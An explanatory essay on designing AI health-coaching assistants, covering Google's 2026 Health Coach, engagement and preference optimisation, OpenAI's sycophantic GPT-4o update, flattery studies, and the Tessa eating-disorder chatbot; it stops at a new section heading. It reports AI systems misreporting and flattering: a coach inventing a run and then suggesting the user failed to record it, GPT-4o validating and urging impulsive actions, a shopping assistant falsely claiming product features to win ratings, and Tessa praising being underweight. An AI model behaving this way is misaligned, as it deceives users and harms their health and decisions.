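Judith would gladly have put up with 19 false warnings for one that stopped her from transferring her roof savings to a fraudster. On these figures, a warning is worth sending if the harm it prevents is more than 19 times as bad as the annoyance of a false one. If she acts on only a third of correct warnings, the harm has to be about 58 times as bad, which justifies a warning about the theft of $3,000 but not about a second dessert. This is a good argument for Forethought's graded responses, since a faint cue annoys the user less than a warning that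 blocks the screen.

The calculation also assumes that the person keeps reading the warnings. Someone who has dismissed 19 needless warnings is likely to dismiss the twentieth, even if it is correct. People can also react against a message they have read. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term reactance in 1966 for the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, sometimes by doing what someone has advised against. If an assistant tells an adult that she should be in bed, she may watch another video partly to show that she can.

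Designers need to know whether a user is reacting against the messages or no longer notices them, because gentler wording might reduce reactance but does nothing for inattention. Designers can't tell which from a swipe, but randomising whether Judith gets her bedtime reminder each night would help. If she put her phone down at the same time with or without the reminder, she would probably be ignoring it. If she put it down later on nights with a reminder, the reminder would be backfiring.

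### The Google Health Coach in 2026

Google has put unrequested comments of this kind at the front of a popular app. It began with a 2025 public preview for some American subscribers to Fitbit Premium, whom Google warned in *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here* to expect "some gaps". The worldwide release began on 19 May 2026, at $9.99 a month. Google described the app's redesigned Today tab as the home of the coach's "proactive insights", which drew on sleep, exercise, food, location, weather and, if users shared them, medical records. Users could also request guidance at any time by pressing "Ask Coach".

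The coach made its first embarrassing mistake before the release, while Will Sattelberg of the technology site 9to5Google was trying the app. It referred to a five-mile run that he had never taken, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would*. When he challenged it, the coach admitted inventing the run but suggested that he might have failed to record it. Better timing would not have fixed this comment, because the run never happened.

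On 27 May, Google published a long list of fixes, reproduced in Android Authority's *Google reveals massive list of fixes and new features* (2026). Google promised that the coach would send shorter messages, comment less on brief walks, refer less often to old or unimportant information and get better at remembering instructions that began "Stop mentioning…". In the language of just-in-time interventions, Google was tightening a decision rule under which almost any activity had warranted a message.

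Complaints continued in June, when TechRadar's *Fitbit's Gemini AI coach is giving users 'unhinged' fitness advice* collected several from Reddit. One user told the coach their walks were slow because their dog kept stopping to sniff. The coach acknowledged this, but later asked whether the user could ditch the dog to speed up. Another user reported similar advice about a toddler, and a third said the coach recommended rest every day. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the coach gave such advice.

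In *I've been using Google Health's new AI Coach for a week*, TechRadar's fitness editor, Matt Evans, called the coach the best health-focused AI assistant he had ever used. He liked that it logged a gym session from his pasted notes and suggested a workout for other muscles later in the week. But after he left his tracker off for a day, the coach described "a full recovery day" instead of recognizing that data was missing. It also kept bringing up a minor cold. Evans praised it for mentioning the cold when he logged a short run, since that helped explain the run, but the repeated mentions were tiresome.

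By the end of July, users were complaining that they couldn't make the coach stop. Android Authority's *Google Health could finally fix its most annoying feature* (2026) reported that some said voting its comments down or asking it to be quiet changed nothing. The article also described an unreleased mute setting found in the app's code. Evans had got a more neutral tone by asking, though it could take several attempts.

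Bhatia's review in August was also mixed. Bhatia liked the brief summaries and notifications throughout the day, which took a few seconds to read and made it unnecessary to study the graphs. But after Bhatia asked once about taking two supplements together before bed, the coach asked almost every evening whether Bhatia was keeping up the routine. Bhatia began asking Google's general chatbot such questions instead. An assistant that keeps bringing up whatever people ask about gives them a reason to tell it less, which makes its later guesses worse.

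Google released the mute setting in mid-August. *Google Health Update Lets You Get Rid of the Coach* (Kellen, 2026) reproduces the release notes, which describe two options. "Standard", the default, kept the coach's unrequested comments on the Today tab, and "No Coach insights" left only summaries of activity and sleep. People could still ask the coach questions under either option. TechRadar noted that users could already turn the coach off altogether before this update, and that some couldn't find the new setting even after updating the app.

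*Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reports that an October update addressed the coach's memory, customisation and communication. At the end of November, Stinson still found dissatisfied users, some of whom said that the coach's comments were accurate but not useful when they arrived. Others considered the coach a minor flaw in a tracker they liked. *Google Health 5.14 rolls out with customizable Today tab and sleep upgrades* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in December that the next version let people rearrange the Today tab by dragging items.

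The August setting suits people who want no comments, but it is too broad for someone like Bhatia, who wanted the summaries without the supplement question. Such a user needs to silence one topic, and has to rely on the coach to remember the request.

### Choices for the designer

The biggest choice is whether the assistant should send unprompted messages at all. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the plan for a later HeartSteps study, separates "pull" components, which are always available in the app, from "push" components, which arrive as notifications. A pull-only assistant interrupts nobody, but it is least useful when people don't think to consult it, and Judith will not open a sleep app at 11:25 with a video playing. A reasonable starting point is to make everything available on request and push only what the user has specifically asked for,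 such as the bedtime reminder. Other observations can wait on a screen that she opens when she likes, though Google's coach shows that even those can annoy people if they get in the way of the numbers they came to see.

A frequency cap limits the damage from a bad rule but doesn't fix the rule. Suppose the broad detector, which produces 18 warnings a week, may send only three. If it picks them at random, Judith will get a correct warning about once every seven weeks. A cap therefore works only if the software can rank its messages by importance. The cap should also cover all five of her goals together, because five separate limits of one message a day would still allow 35 a week.

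Quiet periods should cover driving, meetings and phone calls as well as sleep. Messages held back during these periods should usually expire. If the 10:50 prompt to walk reaches Judith at noon, as she is sitting down to lunch, it will be stale. Bedtime reminders need an exception, since they are due just when most people would want silence, and the user should be the one to grant it. The software can also lengthen the gap after each ignored message, from one day to two and then four, so that someone who has stopped responding soon hears very little. (Besides all this, users need a way to switch coaching off entirely.)

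The assistant should also stop sending messages that are no longer needed. If Judith puts her phone away by eleven on most nights for a month, the assistant could start skipping the reminder on randomly chosen nights. Suppose that over the next eight weeks she succeeds on about 80% of the 28 nights with a reminder and about 80% of the 28 without. Either she now keeps the habit without help or the reminder never helped much, and the assistant can stop sending it either way. With so few nights, the reminder could still be raising or lowering her success rate by as much as 20 percentage points. But Judith can ask for the reminder back if stopping was a mistake, whereas a needless reminder would keep interrupting her every night.

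## Choosing what the assistant is optimised for

An assistant will only drop a reminder Judith no longer needs if its developers count that as a success. If they measure success by how often she opens the app, dropping the reminder counts as a failure. Developers optimise such an assistant twice, when they train the language model and when they decide which version of the product to keep. Either stage can produce an assistant that flatters or nags its users.

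### How training and product tests go wrong

Developers usually train a language model partly on people's preferences between answers. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, A's score is one point higher than B's. The developers then adjust the language model to write higher-scoring replies. The scores depend on what raters thought as they read, so a reply doesn't score higher for helping someone a month later.

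Suppose Judith writes that she slept badly, gave up on cooking and feels she has let herself down. One reply says that she had a hard day and deserved a treat. Another kindly points out that this is her third short night and that she watched videos before each of them. If most raters prefer the first reply, training will push the model towards sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts don't justify. Training can also make the assistant nag, because raters judge each message on its own. They may well prefer a lively reminder that mentions her blood pressure to a dull one, but they aren't shown the fortieth such reminder of the month or given the option of sending nothing.

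Once the model is trained, the company runs A/B tests, in which it gives different versions of the product to different groups of users and keeps the version with the better figures. Those figures often measure engagement, or how much people use the product, through opens, minutes, replies, streaks and renewals. Selecting for opens favours nagging, since an extra notification can hardly reduce opens in the short run. Selecting for renewals discourages nagging that drives people away, but it can favour flattery, because Judith is less likely to cancel an assistant that tells her she is doing brilliantly.

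### Two policies over 28 days

Suppose Judith's assistant could follow either of two policies for the next 28 days. Under Policy A, it sends six messages a day. She opens half of them and, after time to reflect, endorses 20% of those she opened. Under Policy B, it sends one message a day. She opens 80% of them and, after time to reflect, endorses 70% of those she opened.

| Over 28 days | Policy A | Policy B |
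|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 168 | 28 |
| Messages opened | 84 | 22.4 |
| Messages later endorsed | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| Endorsed messages as a share of those sent | 10% | 56% |

Judith opens 84 messages under A, compared with 22 under the alternative. She also opens at least one message on more days under A, about 27.6 compared with 22.4 if each open is independent of the others. A team that looked at either figure would choose A. But the endorsed totals are almost the same, about 17 and 16, and A interrupts her 140 more times.

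Replacing opens with endorsements doesn't fix this by itself, because A still has the slightly higher total. The share of messages endorsed favours B, but an assistant could do better still on that measure by sending one excellent message a month. A workable score has to count the benefit and charge for the interruptions:

$$\text{score} = E - cN$$

Here $E$ is the number of endorsed messages, $N$ is the number sent, and $c$ is the harm of an interruption as a fraction of the value of an endorsed message. A sends 140 more messages than B and produces 1.12 more endorsed ones, so B scores higher whenever $c$ is above $1.12/140$, or 1 in 125. A is the better policy only if Judith would put up with 125 extra interruptions for one more message that she was glad of.

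This score treats all endorsed messages as equally valuable, though a warning that saved her roof money would be worth more than a good tip about pasta. It also ignores any benefit from messages she read on the lock screen without opening. Still, the makers would have to choose a value for $c$, whereas a team that counts opens has in effect set it to zero.

### Why better training signals are hard to get

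Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the usual training methods suit tasks like summarising and coding, where people can judge an answer at once, but not advice about how to live. In their account, preference ratings cover a single session and reward whatever feels supportive at the time, so models trained on them learn to treat sympathy and endorsement as the same thing. "That sounds exhausting" expresses sympathy, but "you were right to skip your walk" endorses a decision and may be false.

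The outcomes that matter also arrive late, and it is hard to tell which answer caused them, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. If Judith is sleeping better in December, the cause could be one of 28 reminders, a conversation about her phone charger or a quieter month at work. Developers could compare large groups of users, but the groups would have to be very large. Suppose a better bedtime message raises the share of users who report sleeping well a month later from 50% to 51%. A developer would need about 39,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the same message raised the share of thumbs-up ratings by ten points, about 390 users in each group would be enough, and the ratings would come in that evening. Developers tend to train assistants on whichever data is plentiful, even if it measures the wrong thing.

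Tests of single sessions miss damage that builds up over many sessions. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. Similarly, an assistant could truthfully tell Judith that one late night won't hurt her, but do so on twenty nights in a month.

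Anderson and colleagues add that usage-based pricing and retention targets push companies in the same direction. This is plausible, but they argue from incentives and offer no data on how far such targets have shaped any model. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar case about training and adds possible long-term harms to people's thinking skills, relationships and sense of identity.

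### The update that users liked

OpenAI has documented a case in which both stages failed. In April 2025 it updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, which is a concern for any coaching assistant that keeps months of notes.

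OpenAI's product tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

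OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because the update combined several changes, the explanation can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The A/B test's failure is clearer, because it counted users' approval in the update's favour when that approval came partly from the model being better at winning it. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

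### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery was in 11 language models, using thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Those models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

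The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of what the person had done. People who got approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

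In the two other experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who read a critical one. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no detectable difference to people's judgements, and neither did telling them that a human had written it. Making a coaching assistant sound less warm therefore won't solve the problem if it still endorses whatever the user did.

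These experiments have two important limitations. They compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, so the difference could come partly from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. The "dependence" in the paper's title is mostly a stated intention to return after one encounter, which is very different from relying on a coach.

The later study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) fills much of both gaps. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, including habits such as neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better after conversations and found them more helpful. But by the end they were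 slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

Three weeks of flattery did modest harm on one measure, which the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance, and no detectable harm to mood. One possible benefit was that the sycophantic group reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. Getting people to act is a large part of coaching, but the advice also has to be good, and in this study the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred than that of the other two chatbots.

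In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose which chatbot to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is evidence against the hope that users will reject flattery once they can compare it with something else.

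### Minutes, loneliness and attachment

Time spent is another common measure of success, and the largest early trial of it came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

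People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had started out. But people chose how much to use it, and a bad month might have led someone to use it more, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

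In the randomised part, however, the expressive voice led to the longest use, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet after adjusting for time spent, its users were slightly less lonely than text users (by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and less dependent (by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). The differences were tiny, and with heavy use the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared. Together, the results suggest that time spent is a poor measure of either benefit or harm, since a design that attracts more use isn't necessarily worse for people and its heaviest users don't necessarily benefit most.

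*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether first impressions last. In this British trial, researchers altered the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less inclined to befriend its user, then had 2,028 adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People did not find the friendly versions more helpful at any stage.

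Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, though their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions. First-session ratings would therefore have overstated how much people liked a friendly coach, and measuring how much they wanted to continue might have overstated how much it helped them.

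Both trials studied conversation rather than sleep or exercise coaching, but Bloom's chatbot also increased time in the app without a clear increase in physical activity.

### Asking people later

The most direct remedy is to collect ratings after people have seen how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this should help. A rating given straight after a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation:

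$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid \text{what the user believes after the conversation}\,]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid \text{outcomes predicted without using the conversation}\,]$$

$U$ is how well things actually go for the user. Telling Judith that she can make up for lost sleep on Saturday can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ without improving her week. It is much harder for the assistant to use flattery to inflate a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what it said.

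Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with a language model playing the customer in both cases. They tested the assistants with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings sometimes falsely claimed that a product had the required feature.

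| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Judged by immediate ratings alone, the two would have looked equally good. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, but shopping is an easy case, because the researchers could look up a television's resolution. Nobody can look up whether a message about her phone made Judith's life better, so a simulator's answer would be a guess.

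A coaching assistant can wait before asking users for feedback. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first for evaluation and then, if they prove valid, for training. Judith's assistant might ask her at lunch each Thursday about one randomly chosen message from the previous week. She would give only four answers a month, but 10,000 users would give 40,000.

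However, follow-ups can be gamed, even if nobody intends it. Software that is rewarded for favourable answers might learn to ask when the user has slept well, to mention her progress just before the question, or to persuade her that it has helped. The software that sends the messages should therefore not control when the follow-up arrives, which message it covers or how it is worded.

The survey result also depends on who answers. Suppose that out of 100 users, 60 still have the assistant after three months. 80% of them endorse it, but only 20% of the 40 who left would. A survey of current users would show 80% endorsement, but the figure for everyone who started is 56%. To find that figure, the company has to ask the people who left as well, though many won't reply.

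Even honest answers can mislead, because people rationalise. Someone who has paid for a year and put up with 300 bedtime reminders has a motive to believe they were worth it. As with Mary's health plan, that person might have been equally content with a different assistant. Asking later removes the influence of a pleasant conversation, but it also gives people longer to get used to whatever they have. Developers should therefore treat endorsement as one piece of evidence and check it against what people did and how they fared.

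### Progress, regret and cheaper substitutes

Flattery can inflate a user's opinion of an assistant more easily than her measured progress towards a goal. If the assistant says that Judith is sleeping more, she can check her watch. But the assistant also helps to set her targets, so if developers reward it for how many she reaches, it can score well by making them easier. Measuring her change from a baseline avoids that problem. An assistant could still badger her into 9,000 steps that she resents, and a harsh one might score well on steps for months before she gave up.

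Measuring regret captures some of what measuring progress misses. The assistant could ask Judith whether she wishes it had kept quiet, or watch for signs such as a change to a target that she soon reverses. She can regret a message that spoiled her evening, but she will rarely know when a message she never received would have helped, so an assistant trained only to avoid regret will say very little. Regret is more useful for setting the cost $c$ in the score above, with endorsement as the benefit.

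All these signals are slow, so Anderson and colleagues suggest using quicker ones alongside them. Developers could score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping people to see another person's point of view or distinguishing sympathy from endorsement. They could also train a model to predict from the start of a conversation how it will turn out, and use that prediction as an early reward. Comparing whole conversations and favouring those that left people with less regret would take more work. The quicker measures will be only as good as the research connecting them to outcomes, and an assistant can learn to imitate good habits as easily as it learned to flatter.

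Some people would change the product rather than the training, with clearer settings and fewer notifications. This is quicker, and it may be enough for an assistant that nags, since the number of messages is a product decision. It is less promising for one that flatters. Anderson and colleagues argue that if training still rewards approval, the product's rules will keep conflicting with the model's learned behaviour.

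### What the company gets paid for

A coach funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. Subscription revenue doesn't depend on time spent, and if each conversation costs the company money to run, the company may even prefer customers who talk less. But it still needs them to renew. At $9.99 a month, the price of Google's coach at its release, a user who builds a habit in four months and leaves brings in about $40, while one who still feels in need of help after two years brings in about $240. The company also earns money from people who have forgotten they subscribe.

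So subscriptions probably reduce the pressure to nag users, but have less effect on the pressure to flatter them or keep them dependent. This argument is based on incentives, which a company can resist if it cares about its reputation or its users.

A bolder idea is to pay the company when users no longer need its assistant. An employer or health insurer might pay it a fixed sum when a user has kept up a habit for three months without reminders. The company would then gain from doing what a boosting assistant is supposed to do, which is to make itself unnecessary.

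Judith would delete the app if she no longer needed it, but also if she couldn't stand it, so a company paid for every departure could make a lot of money from an unbearable app. Payment therefore has to depend on people's habits, measured with their consent after they leave. The company might still recruit people who were about to succeed anyway, but comparing users with similar people who weren't offered the app would expose this. It might also withdraw help too soon, which holding back part of the fee for a year would discourage. Some people will want help indefinitely, as they might from a personal trainer, and a scheme that treats their staying as a failure would serve them badly.

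### An unused coach helps nobody

Defenders of engagement reasonably reply that a coach can do no good once its user has switched it off, and people do switch off coaches that annoy them. Suppose a blunt coach adds 10 minutes of sleep a night for people who keep using it, but only 30% do. A gentler one adds 6 minutes and keeps 60%. Averaged over everyone who started, the blunt coach adds 3 minutes and the gentle one 3.6. On those figures, a developer who ignored retention would pick the worse product.

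But retention enters this calculation only as a multiplier. An assistant that flatters its users, keeps 95% of them and adds no sleep scores zero. Engagement is most useful as a warning. If half of Judith's fellow users stop opening the assistant in the second week, something is wrong, and the developers should find out what. Rising use doesn't by itself show that the assistant is helping.

Anderson and colleagues accept that many people would find a coach trained for their long-term good intrusive or moralising. They therefore want it to be opt-in, alongside the ordinary assistant, and want users to be able to overrule it. They add that the option needs checking too, since labels and default settings can still steer what people choose.

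In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people picked the flattering assistant, which raises a doubt about relying on users' choices. But they chose just after talking about a personal problem, when being understood probably mattered most. Someone setting up a coach on a quiet Sunday may choose differently. If Judith asks for bluntness on Sunday and for comfort late on Wednesday night, the assistant can be gentler on Wednesday without telling her anything false.

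## Protecting people whom tracking can harm most

The bluntness that Judith asks for on a Sunday could seriously hurt someone with an eating disorder, and a trial of her assistant might never show it. Suppose 1,000 people use a coach for a year. On a 100-point wellbeing scale, 950 of them gain one point and the other 50 lose ten. The average is still a gain:

$$\frac{950 \times 1 - 50 \times 10}{1{,}000} = +0.45$$

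A trial with 200 participants would include about ten people from the vulnerable group, and only five of them would get the coach. Researchers often exclude vulnerable people for ethical reasons, so the trial might include none.

Several overlapping groups seem most at risk. People with an eating disorder, or close to developing one, may treat a calorie target as a limit to stay well below. People who are anxious about their sleep or health may read a poor score as a diagnosis. Compulsive exercisers follow rigid rules to relieve distress, and a step target gives them another. Someone with depression may take a missed walk as further proof of failure, which is the self-critical kind of perfectionism. Teenagers are a concern because eating disorders and other mental illnesses often begin in adolescence.

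### Calorie counters and eating disorders

ABC News' *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, describes concerns about badges, streaks and reminders in apps such as MyFitnessPal and Noom. Courtney Simpson, who directs an eating-disorder service in Seattle, says these features bring people back to calorie goals that are often too low, and that the resulting shame may contribute to binge eating. Isabella Anderberg, a psychologist at Flinders University, sees a higher risk of misuse among users who already think they ought to be thin. But Angela Drury, an English professor who has used such apps for over ten years, says they keep her on track. She enjoys the badges, though a notification that she hadn't entered her lunch felt like a scolding.

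The warnings are clearer than the research behind them. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Seven of the eight one-off surveys that used an overall measure of disordered eating found more of it among people who used trackers. In one of the largest surveys in the review, of 1,357 people, Messer and colleagues found that those who had ever used a calorie-tracking app scored much higher (d = 0.94). This means a randomly chosen user would score higher than a randomly chosen non-user about 75% of the time. People who tracked because of their weight or shape scored higher than those who tracked for their health, which is consistent with Anderberg's view.

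Experiments, in which researchers decide who gets a tracker, have mostly found no harm. The best of them assigned about 200 undergraduate women to use MyFitnessPal for a month or not. Afterwards, the researchers detected no difference between the groups in disordered eating, fasting, binge eating or compulsive exercise. In an Australian experiment, women who wore a Fitbit for ten days reported less dietary restraint and less binge eating than those who didn't, although the randomisation was poor. A third trial followed 250 adults in a weight-loss programme for a year. It found no more disordered eating among those told to use MyFitnessPal, but many participants dropped out or didn't use the app as instructed.

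Disordered eating may lead people to use trackers, which could reconcile the surveys with the experiments. In a Canadian study, people with an eating-disorder diagnosis had about five times the odds of having tracked their activity in the past year. A wish to be thinner could also cause both the tracking and the disordered eating. Or the influence could run both ways, with someone already worried about her weight downloading an app that makes the worry worse.

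The experiments can't rule out that last possibility, because they left out the people it concerns. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which draws on the same month-long MyFitnessPal trial, reports that the trial excluded anyone who had ever had an eating disorder, had scored as high-risk or had tracked their diet in the past year. The trial is therefore good evidence that a month of calorie counting is safe for most women at low risk, but it provides almost no evidence about the people it excluded.

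People with eating disorders often blame diet and fitness apps. Moody and colleagues describe a survey at an eating-disorder clinic in which 83% of the 78 patients who had used MyFitnessPal said it had contributed at least somewhat to their illness. In *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (Eikey, 2021), 24 participants described how the apps' focus on numbers and some kinds of feedback triggered or worsened their symptoms. Patients can be mistaken about what made them ill, and neither study can show how they would have fared without an app. But patients would be the first to notice harm, and it would be reckless to wait for a trial before taking their reports seriously.

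The evidence on exercise is split in the same way. All seven surveys in the review that measured excessive or compulsive exercise linked it in some way to trackers, while four experimental studies found no such effect. In a survey of 321 British school pupils, aged 13 on average, how much the pupils monitored their exercise was unrelated to compulsive exercise, but those who felt obliged to track were more rigid about exercise and enjoyed it less. Feeling obliged to track may therefore be the sign to look for.

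There is little other evidence on adolescents, and it conflicts. One American study followed 1,446 people and found that those who used diet or activity apps in adolescence had more disordered eating as young adults. A later follow-up of 138 of them found no link between disordered eating and the type of app, though using apps to manage weight still predicted an increase in disordered eating. In a British school, 62 pupils aged 14 and 15 became less dissatisfied with their bodies after five weeks with a Fitbit, but the study had no comparison group.

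None of this establishes that badges or reminders are the harmful part, because Moody and colleagues couldn't compare individual features.

### The pursuit of perfect sleep

Scoring sleep can backfire, since trying harder to sleep well can make sleep worse. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, explains that sleep depends partly on relaxing and letting it happen, so monitoring it and worrying about normal variation can keep people awake. Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "orthosomnia" in *Orthosomnia*, where they described three patients preoccupied with their tracker data. Such patients sought treatment because a device had shown short or restless sleep, and some pursued ideal sleep in the hope of feeling better during the day.

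Three cases show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues surveyed 523 adults for *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (2024). They counted people as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored highly on a questionnaire about sleep worries. Depending on the questionnaire cut-off, 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% of the sample qualified, which is 9%, 24% or 39% of the 187 people who used trackers.

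These figures probably reflect insomnia more than the effects of trackers. Someone who slept badly for years, worried about it and then bought a watch would count as a case, even if the watch helped. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* notes that the questionnaire was based on statements by insomnia patients and was never intended to measure orthosomnia. The sample was also mostly female, with a median age of 21.

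False feedback gives a cleaner test because it separates the effect of the score from the effect of the night's sleep. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 63 people with insomnia wore a watch that gave them an invented good or bad result when they got up. By evening, those given the bad result felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more tired (d = 0.55) than those given the good one. The two groups performed no differently on a test of basic alertness. The experiment had no group without feedback, so part of the gap may be due to the good result making people feel better.

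Healthy sleepers seem less vulnerable to bad sleep scores. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed 54 of them a made-up score of either 92 or 22 out of 100. The low score had no detectable effect on how they slept over the next week or how much their minds raced at bedtime. But this was a single email to a small group, whereas a watch can show a bad score every morning.

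Accurate numbers can even help people with insomnia, who often sleep more than they think. In *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023) gave 113 people with insomnia symptoms a Fitbit and, in most cases, a headband that recorded brain activity. Half saw their data, and a trainee psychologist explained why it might differ from their impression. The others did not see their data and got general advice on sleep. After five weeks, insomnia was less severe in the group that saw its data (d = 0.51), but daytime impairment and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The benefit may have come more from the explanation, which most watches don't provide, than from the numbers.

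Judith's assistant tells her at seven in the morning that she has had her third short night in a row. That probably does her little harm, but for someone with insomnia, the same message is close to the one in the false-feedback experiment. A weekly summary that explained how much a person's sleep normally varies would be safer.

### The chatbot that gave dieting advice

Trackers can give people only a limited range of messages, while chatbots can give much more varied advice. In May 2023, a chatbot called Tessa, which the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States promoted as a way to prevent eating disorders, gave weight-loss advice to Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She had asked how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her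 to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and to aim to lose one or two pounds a week. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it could worsen the illness of someone who already restricts her food.

The association disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot by then, and Gizmodo noted Maxwell's point that outsiders couldn't tell how many had received similar advice. The association was also closing its telephone helpline. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) described Tessa as a replacement for the helpline's staff, though the association later called the two decisions separate.

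Tessa's designers originally wrote its replies in advance, and *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) tested it on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Compared with women on a waiting list, those who used Tessa were slightly less concerned about weight and shape after six months (d = 0.19) and had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder.

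Even the scripted version made bad mistakes at first. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. The researchers caught such replies because they read the transcripts at least once a month. They replaced automatic praise with neutral wording and used software that detected whether a user's comment was negative. They spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, for a chatbot with 2,409 users.

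In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. Cass says its contract with the association covered the change, while the association says it wasn't told and would have refused. The people who got advice in May 2023 were therefore using a different chatbot from the one in the trial. But generative AI may not have been the only problem. In October 2022 Tessa had urged another user to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass's chief executive says that reply was scripted, but the original designers deny writing it.

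### What Therabot did differently

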